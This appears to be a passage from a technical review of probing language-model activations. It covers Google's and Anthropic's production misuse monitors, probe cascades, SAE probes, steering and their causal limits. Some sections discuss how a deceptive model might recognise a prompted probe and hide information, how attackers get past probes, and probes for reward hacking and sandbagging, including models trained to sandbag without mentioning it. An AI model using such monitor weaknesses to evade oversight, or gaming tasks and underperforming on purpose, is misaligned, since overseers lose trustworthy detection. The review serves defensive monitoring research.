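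The SAE probes in this study used a dictionary of about 500,000 features and took each feature's maximum over all tokens. They also beat plain probes on the last token. But the study didn't include an attention probe on raw activations, a weakness that Kantamneni and colleagues had found in earlier positive results. When the training and test texts differed in language or format, the SAE probes generalised worse than plain ones in two of four tests, while prompted probes did at least as well as plain ones in all four. Combining prompting with SAE probes brought little further gain, perhaps because both help by gathering information spread over many tokens.

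Prompted probing loses some of the efficiency that makes probes attractive, because the model has to process the conversation a second time. Putting the question at the end reduces the extra computation when there are many categories to check, since one pass over the conversation can be reused for all of them. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a deceptive model might recognise the question and hide what it would otherwise reveal. Probes that leave the prompt unchanged don't give the model this cue.

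*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) examines why asking the model to classify an input helps a probe. The request consistently improved detection of malicious inputs from benchmarks that the probe had not trained on. Even asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining the letters, improved the ranking of inputs. Naming the real criterion added precision at low false-alarm rates, which a deployed monitor needs. It remains unclear whether such requests make every property easier for a probe to read or mainly bring out what the model has learned about safety.

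### Harmful requests in very long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Harmless requests, such as a programmer asking for a security review, can look very similar to harmful ones. Length was an even bigger problem, because Gemini accepts about a million tokens and a harmful request may take up a few dozen.

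The probes differ in how they turn many tokens into one score. Let xⱼ be the activation at token j of an input with n tokens. The mean probe averages the token scores:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

The moving-average probe uses the same trained weights w, but keeps a running value that favours recent tokens, and takes its highest point:

Eⱼ = α (w · xⱼ) + (1 − α) Eⱼ₋₁, with E₀ = 0

score = maxⱼ Eⱼ

The team used α = 0.5, as Anthropic had. The other probes first pass each activation through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units, which gives yⱼ. They then use several "heads", each with its own learned vectors. In the attention probe, which Kantamneni and colleagues had introduced with a single head and no network, head h has a vector qₕ for weighting tokens and a vector vₕ for scoring them:

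score = Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)(vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)]

MultiMax drops the weights and takes each head's highest-scoring token:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

The rolling-window probe calculates the attention-weighted average within every run of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest. For one head and the window ending at token t, with aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ):

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, where j runs from t − 9 to t

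score = maxₜ v̄ₜ

An invented example shows how these formulas handle a long input. A harmful request spans 100 consecutive tokens that score 8 each, while all other tokens score −1. The attention value q · yⱼ is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, with one head throughout. The last column is for a harmless text in which one stray token scores 8 but gets no extra attention.

| Probe | Request in 1,000 tokens | Request in 900,000 tokens | Stray token in 900,000 |
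|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 7.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Moving average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| MultiMax | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Rolling window | 8.0 | 8.0 | −0.1 |

The attention probe gives each harmful token about 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. That is enough in a short text, but 900,000 ordinary tokens together still outweigh the harmful request. Taking the maximum score avoids this problem, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. The rolling window is a compromise that requires high scores from several neighbouring tokens.

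The real results follow a similar pattern. The team trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Classifier | Weighted test error | Harmful requests missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 19.7 |
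| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 13.1 |
| Rolling window, scored with MultiMax | 2.50 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 |
| Rolling window (the selected probe) | 2.64 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Attention | 3.53 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| MultiMax | 5.35 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Mean, linear | 6.18 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Moving average, linear | 8.63 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the harmful requests in long inputs, while the selected probe missed 3%. The gap was much smaller on short harmful requests, where the linear probe missed 13.7% and the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed 8.6%. So most of the linear probe's misses came from averaging over a huge number of tokens.

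An attention probe can learn to handle long inputs if it trains on them. One trained this way reached a weighted error of 2.38%, the lowest of any probe, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The selected probe trained only on short inputs. The team also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The final design reached 2.53%, and the two designs that the team examined in detail were both similar to MultiMax.

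### Did a probe beat every language model?

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* states that the rolling-window probe scored with MultiMax outperforms all the language models tested. The paper's table doesn't support this, since Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than the probe and only the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at 3.71%, has a higher one. A later revision of the paper still has both the sentence and the table.

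The weights make the comparison even less clear. The weighted error averages nine error rates, and the formula gives false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2 and missed attacks a weight of 5. But the totals in the table match the individual error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With the stated weight of 5, the error would be about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the best probe and 4.1% for Pro, so the probe would beat Pro, but Flash would still beat every probe. The numbers better support the researchers' more modest claim that their best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro at a tiny fraction of the cost.

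The linear probe might also have done better with different training settings. When the team tested its probes on some of the public datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had used, its linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression and 0.98 for an attention probe. The researchers attributed the low score to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Better training probably wouldn't make averaging over 900,000 tokens work, but it might have narrowed the gap elsewhere, since well-trained logistic regression was only about 0.03 behind the attention probe on these ordinary datasets.

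### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe can be useful without matching a language model if it decides which cases the language model has to see. This arrangement is called a cascade. In Google's version, two thresholds divide the probe's scores into three ranges:

- At or below the lower threshold, the system treats the request as harmless.
- At or above the upper threshold, it treats the request as harmful.
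- In between, it asks a language model and uses that answer.

In a cascade, a probe checks every request and forwards a share f of them to a language model. If the probe costs c per request and the model costs C, the average cost per request is c + fC. When Google's selected probe forwarded 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone. The cheapest cascade that beat Flash cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash alone. The error bars overlap at most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

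A weaker detector can improve a stronger one by screening requests first. Suppose a language model would wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests and correctly flag 90% of harmful ones. A probe first clears 90% of harmless requests and 1% of harmful ones, and the model checks the rest. If their mistakes are independent, false alarms fall from 2% to 0.2%, while detection falls only from 90% to 89.1%. Cunningham and colleagues saw a small gain like this in their 2025 study and suggested the same explanation.

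McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. This combination outperformed the probe alone even when the language model was worse than the probe, which again suggests that the two make different mistakes. It didn't outperform their strongest language model, but it came close with much less compute.

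Determined attackers still get past probes, and a request that the first stage clears may never reach the stronger classifier.

### Anthropic's probe on every layer

Anthropic's probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* keeps the weighted sum but changes almost everything else. At each token, it concatenates the activations from all of the model's layers and computes one linear score. It performed consistently worse with fewer layers. Google's team didn't test an all-layer probe, so nobody has compared the two companies' designs directly.

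The other changes deal with labels. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same question, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that question, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore first average the scores of the latest 16 tokens to get a smoothed score z̄ₜ, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They then weight the loss at each position:

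wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

loss = Σₜ wₜ × (logistic loss of z̄ₜ at position t)

With τ = 1, a position with a smoothed score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe is therefore barely penalized for scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, as long as it confidently flags the harmful part. A single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange brings a large penalty, because the most suspicious position gets the most weight. In the paper's tests, smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best.

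The researchers compared the probe with classifiers they had finetuned from separate language models, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe did better than a classifier built from a small internal model and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining it with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two language-model classifiers, whose mistakes were more alike.

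In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a Haiku classifier. The final score gives the probe slightly more weight than the classifier:

score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, classifying the traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a Haiku-sized classifier on all the traffic. An earlier cascade, with a small language model as its first stage, used eight times as much compute as the new system. Replacing that model with a probe accounts for much of the difference, because the model used about 77% of the earlier cascade's compute.

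This is the strongest evidence that a linear probe can be very useful in production. But it comes from the company that built the system, and the published tests cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Two studies from Goodfire

The main published case of SAE probes winning in a real product is a Goodfire study by Nguyen and colleagues. Google DeepMind acknowledged the study as a counterexample to its own advice about SAEs. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work. The Japanese company Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train only on synthetic messages, but the detector had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

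Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside Rakuten's main model and classified each token from Llama's activations. SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations, and their performance fell less between synthetic and real data. Attention probes came closer to SAE probes but still did worse, even after extensive tuning. SAE probes were also less affected by wrong labels. The SAE probe reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model.

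Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from most earlier ones: the shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger, the SAE's dictionary was fairly small, and each token needed its own label. The inclusion of Japanese may matter most, since on training-like data, SAE probes led in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting but not in English. The SAE was trained on both languages, which may be why it avoided the problems that mostly English SAEs had with translated text in earlier tests. An SAE isn't always necessary for transfer between languages, though. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), probes for malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data transferred strongly from the language they were trained on to another.

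The Rakuten comparison also used nonlinear classifiers. The SAE probe used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the main probe on raw activations used XGBoost. Both worked better than the logistic regression Goodfire had tried. A smaller language model that Goodfire had finetuned for the task matched the SAE probe at finding the exact extent of each item and beat it when partial matches counted. The company's argument for probes is therefore mainly that adding another one takes little compute once the Llama model is running. But running that model takes extra compute, whereas a probe on a model that is already answering the user can reuse its activations.

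In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* returned to one of the simplest methods, the difference of means. Reward hacking means getting a good score by a shortcut, such as finding the answer key, instead of doing the task. The direction computed from simple synthetic examples of code also responded to ordinary text about gaming a measure, such as text about computers designed to do well on speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data.

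Across three leading open models and three common tests for agents, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. These rates depend on a broad definition, which appears to include attempts in which a model reasoned about hidden tests or copied a remembered solution, as well as outright sabotage of the scoring. A direction found this way is not enough to support the title's claim that models "know", but a developer could still use the probe to decide which attempts to inspect.

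### Training with few positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim found in a spam test that extra negatives helped when positives were scarce. They then repeated the comparison with dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B. With 1 to 10 positives, using 340 negatives instead of as many negatives as positives raised the average AUROC of the five best types of probe by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was only 0.007.

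The extra negative examples didn't clearly help on new kinds of data. With them, the email spam detectors' AUROC on text messages rose by 0.012, but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about three percentage points. Varied normal examples may teach a probe only what is normal in the setting they come from.

A language model also wrote additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating 10 or 20 times as many made most probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the synthetic emails, but SAE probes kept improving. Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, which is encouraging for monitoring future models. However, spam is an easy concept, and a company might not be able to trust a misbehaving model to write realistic examples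 of its own misbehaviour.

### What is left of the 2016 method

The single weighted sum is the part of the linear probe with the most mixed record. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe predicted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 88% accuracy, while a linear probe reached 32%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28%, so the 88% probe had not simply learned to answer the questions itself. This is one of the clearest cases of a plain linear probe performing worse than an alternative, although both were trained with the same settings, which may not have suited the linear probe.

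More flexible pooling can also make probes perform worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) converts activations into a form that lets a probe trained on one model work on another. With these converted activations and unbalanced training data, attention probes did consistently worse than a linear probe on activations averaged across tokens. When harmful examples are rare, an attention probe has little data for learning which tokens matter. On ordinary activations from a single model, the attention and linear probes performed similarly.

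Deployed monitors retain the basic setup of Alain and Bengio's method, in which a small classifier learns a labelled property from a frozen model's activations. Anthropic's system still uses a linear score for each token, while Google's selected probe applies a small neural network first. Neither relies on a plain average over tokens. Prompted probing departs further from the original method by changing what the model computes before the probe reads its activations. Alain and Bengio used probes to compare layers, whereas a company that runs a monitor mostly cares whether its alarms are correct.

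## Whether newer methods answered the correlational objection, 2025 to 2026

A probe-based monitor can raise correct alarms even if nobody knows how the model uses the information the probe reads. Claims about how the model works need more evidence, because the model may not use that information at all. SAEs, steering and related tools offered a possible answer to this correlational objection, since researchers can use them to change activations as well as read them.

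### Reading, use and storage

The objection involves three questions about a property:

- Can a classifier read it from the activations?
- Does the model use it to produce its output?
- Does the model store it as a direction?

What a linear probe can read can differ from what a model stores or uses. "Amnesic Probing" found that phrase boundaries were easy to read from BERT's final layer but hardly affected its predictions. Under superposition, a model can also store a concept as a direction that no linear probe can read.

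| Method | Reading | Use | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Shows that this kind of classifier can read the property | Shows nothing directly | Fits a stored direction, but also other arrangements |
| SAE feature | Shows the same, if it is active on the right inputs | Shows nothing until someone changes the feature | Weak evidence, since an SAE describes every activation as a sum of directions |
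| Steering | Shows nothing directly | Shows that the model reacts to the added vector | Weak evidence, since other vectors may have the same effect |
| Activation patching | Shows nothing directly | Shows that the model uses something in the swapped part | Some evidence, if swapping a single direction is enough |

Activation patching swaps activations between two runs of a model. Marks and Tegmark used it to choose which activations to probe for truth, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark used a version that swaps only part of an activation. The basic method is:

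1. Run the model on prompt A and save its activations.
2. Run it on prompt B, which differs in the property of interest and leads to a different answer.
3. Run it on B again, but replace one activation with the saved one from A.
4. Measure how far the answer moves towards the answer for A.

If D is the probability of A's answer minus that of B's answer, the effect is:

(D after patching − D for B) / (D for A − D for B)

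With D at 0.8 for A, −0.6 for B and 0.1 after patching, the effect is 0.7/1.4, or 0.5.

A patched activation comes from a real run, so it is less artificial than one changed by a steering vector. But patching carries over everything that differs between the prompts. Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto", for example, changes the city as well as the truth of the statement. Swapping only the component along a single direction is more specific, but it may create an activation that the model never produces by itself.

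An SAE feature that is merely active when a concept is present faces the same objection as a probe. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, without regard to the model's output. If a network represents a property it doesn't need, as Ravichander and colleagues' networks did, a good SAE should have features for that property too. Unlike a probe, an SAE can't memorise labels, but searching a million features for the one that best fits some labels brings back part of that problem.

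### Splitting a truth probe into SAE features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to find which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively. Their probe, a truth direction from earlier work, separated true from false statements in this setting with an AUROC of 0.98. They measured the model's answer by its margin M, the raw score for "True" minus the raw score for "False", and counted a flip whenever M changed sign.

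They then ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways. If w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the direction of feature i:

alignment with the probe = |w · dᵢ|

sensitivity of the answer = average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|

The second formula estimates how much the margin would change if the feature's strength fᵢ changed slightly. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, although chance would give fewer than one. Finally, the researchers removed sets of 16 features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ for each one.

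| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

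Despite the paper's title, the first row shows that this probe found a direction that affects the model's answers. The shortcut for interpreting that direction failed because it considered only each feature's alignment with the probe. A feature contributes fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the probe's score, which is its strength times its alignment. A feature with alignment 0.9 and strength 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with alignment 0.3 and strength 5 contributes 1.5. When the researchers took strength into account, they found 16 features with nearly the same effect as the whole direction. Those features also changed the probe's score the most, which weakens the claim that the probe reads something different from what drives the model's behaviour.

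The gap between the other sets was smaller in a stricter test, where the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing features aligned only with the probe flipped 8.5%.

It is also uncertain what the removed features represent. In a test on 800 statements, removing features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model did not become more honest. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of evidence of truth, which pushes the model towards "False". Removing features for a general tendency to answer "True" could produce the same pattern.

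The researchers excluded logistic regression from the main experiment because its weights were unstable. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% regardless of the penalty on large weights. But of the 30 SAE features that mattered most to the unpenalised probe, only about four were still in the top 30 under the strongest penalty. Two probes can therefore be almost equally accurate but rely on largely different features, and which features a probe relies on may depend on a training setting.

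SAE features can mislead in the same way. Tiwari and colleagues cite Ma and others, who found that features chosen because they seemed to represent reasoning often responded to associated words.

### When the label matches the dataset

Reasoning is particularly difficult to probe for because people usually collect examples of different kinds of reasoning from different benchmarks. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, labelling one benchmark deductive (applying rules), one inductive (generalising from examples) and one abductive (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B predicted these labels with 100% accuracy.

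A probe for the source dataset also scored 100%, because the two sets of labels were identical. The researchers then used regression to predict each activation from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance for three classes. They concluded that the probe had detected only task format.

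But this drop would have occurred even if the model had three distinct ways of reasoning. Subtracting what the dataset predicts gives all three datasets nearly the same mean activation, and Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier trained with a standard loss can beat a constant guess when the means are equal. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove real signal, and suggest leaving the dataset out of the regression as a next step. Their result shows that this common design can't distinguish reasoning from format, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title makes.

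In the steering test, adding the difference between two class means corrected 40.0% of answers the model had previously got wrong, but random directions of the same size corrected 31.7% on average. The reported p-value of 0.286 corresponds to five of the 20 random directions doing at least as well. Without that comparison, the 40.0% might look like causal evidence, which is why steering experiments need random directions as a control. The test used at most 15 questions, so it can't rule out a moderate effect.

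A better approach is to collect data in which the property and the format vary separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* does this, at least partly, for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. It uses four groups of data and rewritten prompts, and reports that the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise to free-form prompts. Anthropic's text explanations of Claude's activations could have a similar weakness, because they indicated test recognition far more often on benchmarks than in ordinary conversations.

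### Predicting activations from properties

To measure how much of an activation each property accounts for, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, applied the reverse method from neuroscience to speech and text models. Their "encoding probe" is a linear regression that predicts activations from five groups of properties: acoustics, speech sounds, speaker identity, grammar and words. They measure its error as

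unexplained variance = squared prediction error / total variance of the activations

They then leave out one group, refit the regression and record how much the unexplained variance rises. This puts all the groups on the same scale and accounts for their overlap.

In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These scores aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty. In the encoding probe, leaving out speech sounds worsened the regression's fit more than leaving out speaker identity, although ordinary probes identified the speaker more accurately. In the last few layers of a version finetuned to identify speakers, the regression explained almost nothing without speaker identity. Leaving out speech sounds made almost no difference in those layers, although an ordinary probe could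 still identify them better than chance.

The method also helps test the old suspicion that probes for grammar mostly recognise words. In both BERT and the speech models, adding grammatical features improved the prediction even when the regression already included the words. But the grammatical features included a word's position and the length of the sentence, so some of the improvement may have come from these.

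Shen and colleagues say that the encoding probe is observational and can't establish what a model uses. As an invented example, suppose an activation contains two numbers, 10 times a speaker property and 0.5 times a sound property, where the two properties vary independently with a variance of 1. A probe can read both perfectly, but the speaker property accounts for 99.75% of the variance. If the next layer multiplies the second number by 20, the sound property affects the output as much as the speaker property does, so a property can be important even if it accounts for little of the variance.

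### How much of a network its readable factors explain

Kutluozen and colleagues used nearly the same measure to test how a network stores information. They call it reverse predictivity. If z(x) is the list of factors behind input x, such as the positions of objects in a picture, and f(x) is the activation, then:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

E is the average over inputs, and W and μ are the weights and constants that best predict the activations. A value of 1 means the activation is exactly a linear function of the factors.

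In the simulation, a random network about 100 units wide was enough for near-perfect linear reading of two factors, but reverse R² stayed near 0.2 even in much wider networks. Most of the variance came from nonlinear combinations of the factors. Training could change reverse R². At a width of 1,024, it was 0.99 in a network trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 in one trained without it, although a probe could read the factors perfectly from both.

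Reverse R² has a ceiling below 1 in most networks, because a linear prediction of the activations from r factors can vary along at most r dimensions. The ceiling is the share of variance along the r directions in which the activations vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues tested six vision transformers on generated scenes. On one set of scenes, DINOv3-B/16 reached 35% of its ceiling for 12 object positions, while an untrained copy reached 5%. On photographs of faces, two trained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, depending on the model and the kind of activation.

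The results from these real models are also somewhat reassuring about ordinary probes, because at realistic widths a random network was less readable than a trained one. A probe on DINOv3-B/16 explained 88% of the variance in object positions, while a probe on an untrained copy explained 33%, or 66% with a better-tuned penalty. In the DINOv3 family, larger models were easier to read, but the factors explained a smaller share of the variance in their representations.

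All the real models in the study were vision models, and Kutluozen and colleagues left language models to future work. A low score would be hard to interpret in a language model, because reverse predictivity tests whether chosen factors dominate an activation, which is a much stricter requirement than storing a concept as a direction. If a model stores hundreds of active concepts as directions, each one will account for little of the variance. The researchers predict that where the score is low, steering directions should work on familiar data and get worse on new combinations or shifted data. Others could test this prediction on language models.

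### New combinations of concepts

New combinations of concepts are also where superposition should hurt most. Barin-Pacela and colleagues train classifiers on some pairs of concepts and test them on a held-out pair. As a small example, suppose three concepts lie in two dimensions, in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6), and the probe has to detect the first.

| Active concepts | Activation | Role | Score along (1.8, 0.6) |
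|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | (1, 1) | positive, training | 2.4 |
| Second and third | (−0.8, 0.4) | negative, training | −1.2 |
| First and third | (0.2, −0.6) | positive, test | 0 |

A difference-of-means probe learns the direction (1.8, 0.6), with a threshold of 0.6, halfway between the training scores. The probe misses the new pair because the third concept partly cancels the first. Someone who knew the three directions could still get the right answer, since only the first and third concepts can add up to (0.2, −0.6) with positive strengths.

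That kind of search is called sparse coding. For each activation x, it looks for strengths hᵢ that minimise

½‖x − Σᵢ hᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |hᵢ|

An SAE instead computes all the strengths in one step with a fixed encoder, which may not work well on combinations that were rare or absent in its training data.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite theoretical results that nonlinear methods need roughly k ln(n/k) dimensions to recover a model's concepts, while linear methods need roughly (k²/ln k) ln(n/k), where n is the number of concepts and k is the number active at once. For a million concepts with 100 active, that is about 920 dimensions for nonlinear methods and 20,000 for linear ones. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which would be enough for nonlinear methods but too few for linear ones.

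These formulas leave out unknown constants, so they are more reliable for estimating growth than exact limits. For the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 concepts and 34 active on average, the second formula gives about 2,000 dimensions. The benchmark had only 768, yet its linear probes did very well on the most common concepts. A formula that covers every possible combination of concepts can give a much higher number than typical combinations need.

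In the researchers' simulations, sparse coding with the true directions classified held-out combinations with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 concepts. With directions it learned from data, it reached 92% for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more concepts, the learned directions became poor and sparse coding was less accurate than the probe. SAE features offered no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

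The paper's two versions give different explanations for why SAEs fail. According to the published abstract, the fixed encoder is the cause, and sparse coding helps substantially even with an SAE's own dictionary. According to the updated version, changing the encoder doesn't close the gap, because many of the dictionary's directions are wrong. The updated explanation fits the results of *SynthSAEBench*, where SAEs also failed to recover the true features.

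The researchers also tried sparse coding on Gemma-2-2B with eight SAEBench tasks. This table gives the corrected accuracies in percent. Every column uses a logistic probe as the final classifier.

| Task | Sparse coding | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions, set 1 | 96.96 | 95.71 | 96.86 |
| Professions, set 2 | 95.53 | 93.55 | 95.28 |
| Professions, set 3 | 93.47 | 92.21 | 93.11 |
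| Product reviews, category | 91.89 | 89.65 | 91.55 |
| Product reviews, sentiment | 96.97 | 95.45 | 96.80 |
| Programming languages | 96.71 | 96.33 | 96.83 |
| News topics | 94.93 | 94.62 | 94.55 |
| Languages | 99.87 | 99.50 | 99.94 |
| Average | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

Sparse coding beat the SAE on every task, but its average lead over raw activations was only 0.17 points. None of these tasks holds out combinations of concepts, so the failure the theory predicts has not been tested on a real language model.

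Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition compresses the activations passed between layers, but not individual neurons. Most probes and SAEs read those activations, so this compression would still be a problem for them.

### One vector, four tasks

Steering is the most common way to argue that a model uses a direction. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a November 2026 note by Hewitt, makes that argument harder to support. Hewitt, who had introduced control tasks with Liang in 2019, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly it is added. In a second experiment, two vectors each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

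Both results conflict with the version of the linear representation hypothesis that Olah considered most important, in which features combine by addition and a longer vector means a more intense feature. An invented example shows how a network can behave this way. Let s be the strength along one direction, and suppose a later layer computes

ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

This equals 1 at s = 2 and 0 when s is below 1 or above 3. A second copy with thresholds 3, 4 and 5 responds at s = 4 instead, so the same direction can trigger one behaviour at strength 2 and another at strength 4.

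Successful steering is still causal evidence in a narrow sense, because adding the vector changed the output, but it doesn't show that the model uses that direction for that concept on ordinary inputs. Someone who tried Hewitt's vector at only one strength might have named it after one task and missed the other three.

Critics can reply that Hewitt searched for these vectors with gradient descent, while a difference of means or an SAE feature is more natural. Hewitt sees no reason to call those more natural, and challenges critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts. The critics' reply still has some merit, because the existence of strange directions doesn't show that directions found in other ways are usually strange, and a difference of means at least connects averages of activations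 that the model produced.

Strength matters for ordinary steering too. Adding a vector turns the activation towards a concept and also changes its length, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* separates these two effects. A related forum post, *A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, describes the criticism that the change in length can push activations outside their normal range and degrade the model. A convincing experiment would therefore try several strengths, compare the vector with random ones, and check that removing the direction weakens the behaviour when it occurs naturally. Tiwari and colleagues ran the last check by removing their truth direction.

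A failure to steer is also ambiguous, because the model may still use the property, but not through one consistent direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the differences between paired positive and negative activations point in similar directions.

### What the newer tools have answered

Researchers have made the most progress on whether a model uses a property, but mainly by changing activations, which doesn't require an SAE. In the truth experiment, removing the probe's direction had at least as large an effect as removing any of the sets of 16 features. The SAE helped narrow down where the effect came from. Removing the whole direction left about 82% of answers unchanged, so a direction can affect behaviour without controlling most of it.

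An activation explainer's text shows what the explainer could infer from an activation. Like a probe's accuracy, it doesn't show whether the model uses that information, which takes an intervention to test. Anthropic's researchers did intervene in their rhyming experiment, where they edited an explanation and used the result to change the next line of the poem.

Some newer work starts from what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) take this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.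 A label based only on when a feature is active could miss its function in the same way.

Whether models store information as directions is the least settled question. SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sums of directions, so their success at reconstruction can't prove that they are. The strongest direct evidence still comes from cases such as the Othello model, where changing a direction had the predicted effect on many different boards.

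### Whether a monitor needs a causal answer

To detect misuse, a probe needs a correlation with the property that holds on real traffic and when people try to evade detection. It usually doesn't matter whether the model uses the property. A request for help with a weapon is harmful because of what the user wrote, so a probe that recognises it reliably is useful even if the probe's direction has no effect on the reply.

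Linear probes have more trouble detecting a model's hidden behaviour when the text doesn't reveal it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). In the usual tests, system prompts or written reasoning can reveal the behaviour. The AUROC for sandbagging was 0.89 with such evidence in the text, but 0.51, close to chance, on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it. The corresponding figures for bias were 0.74 and 0.58.

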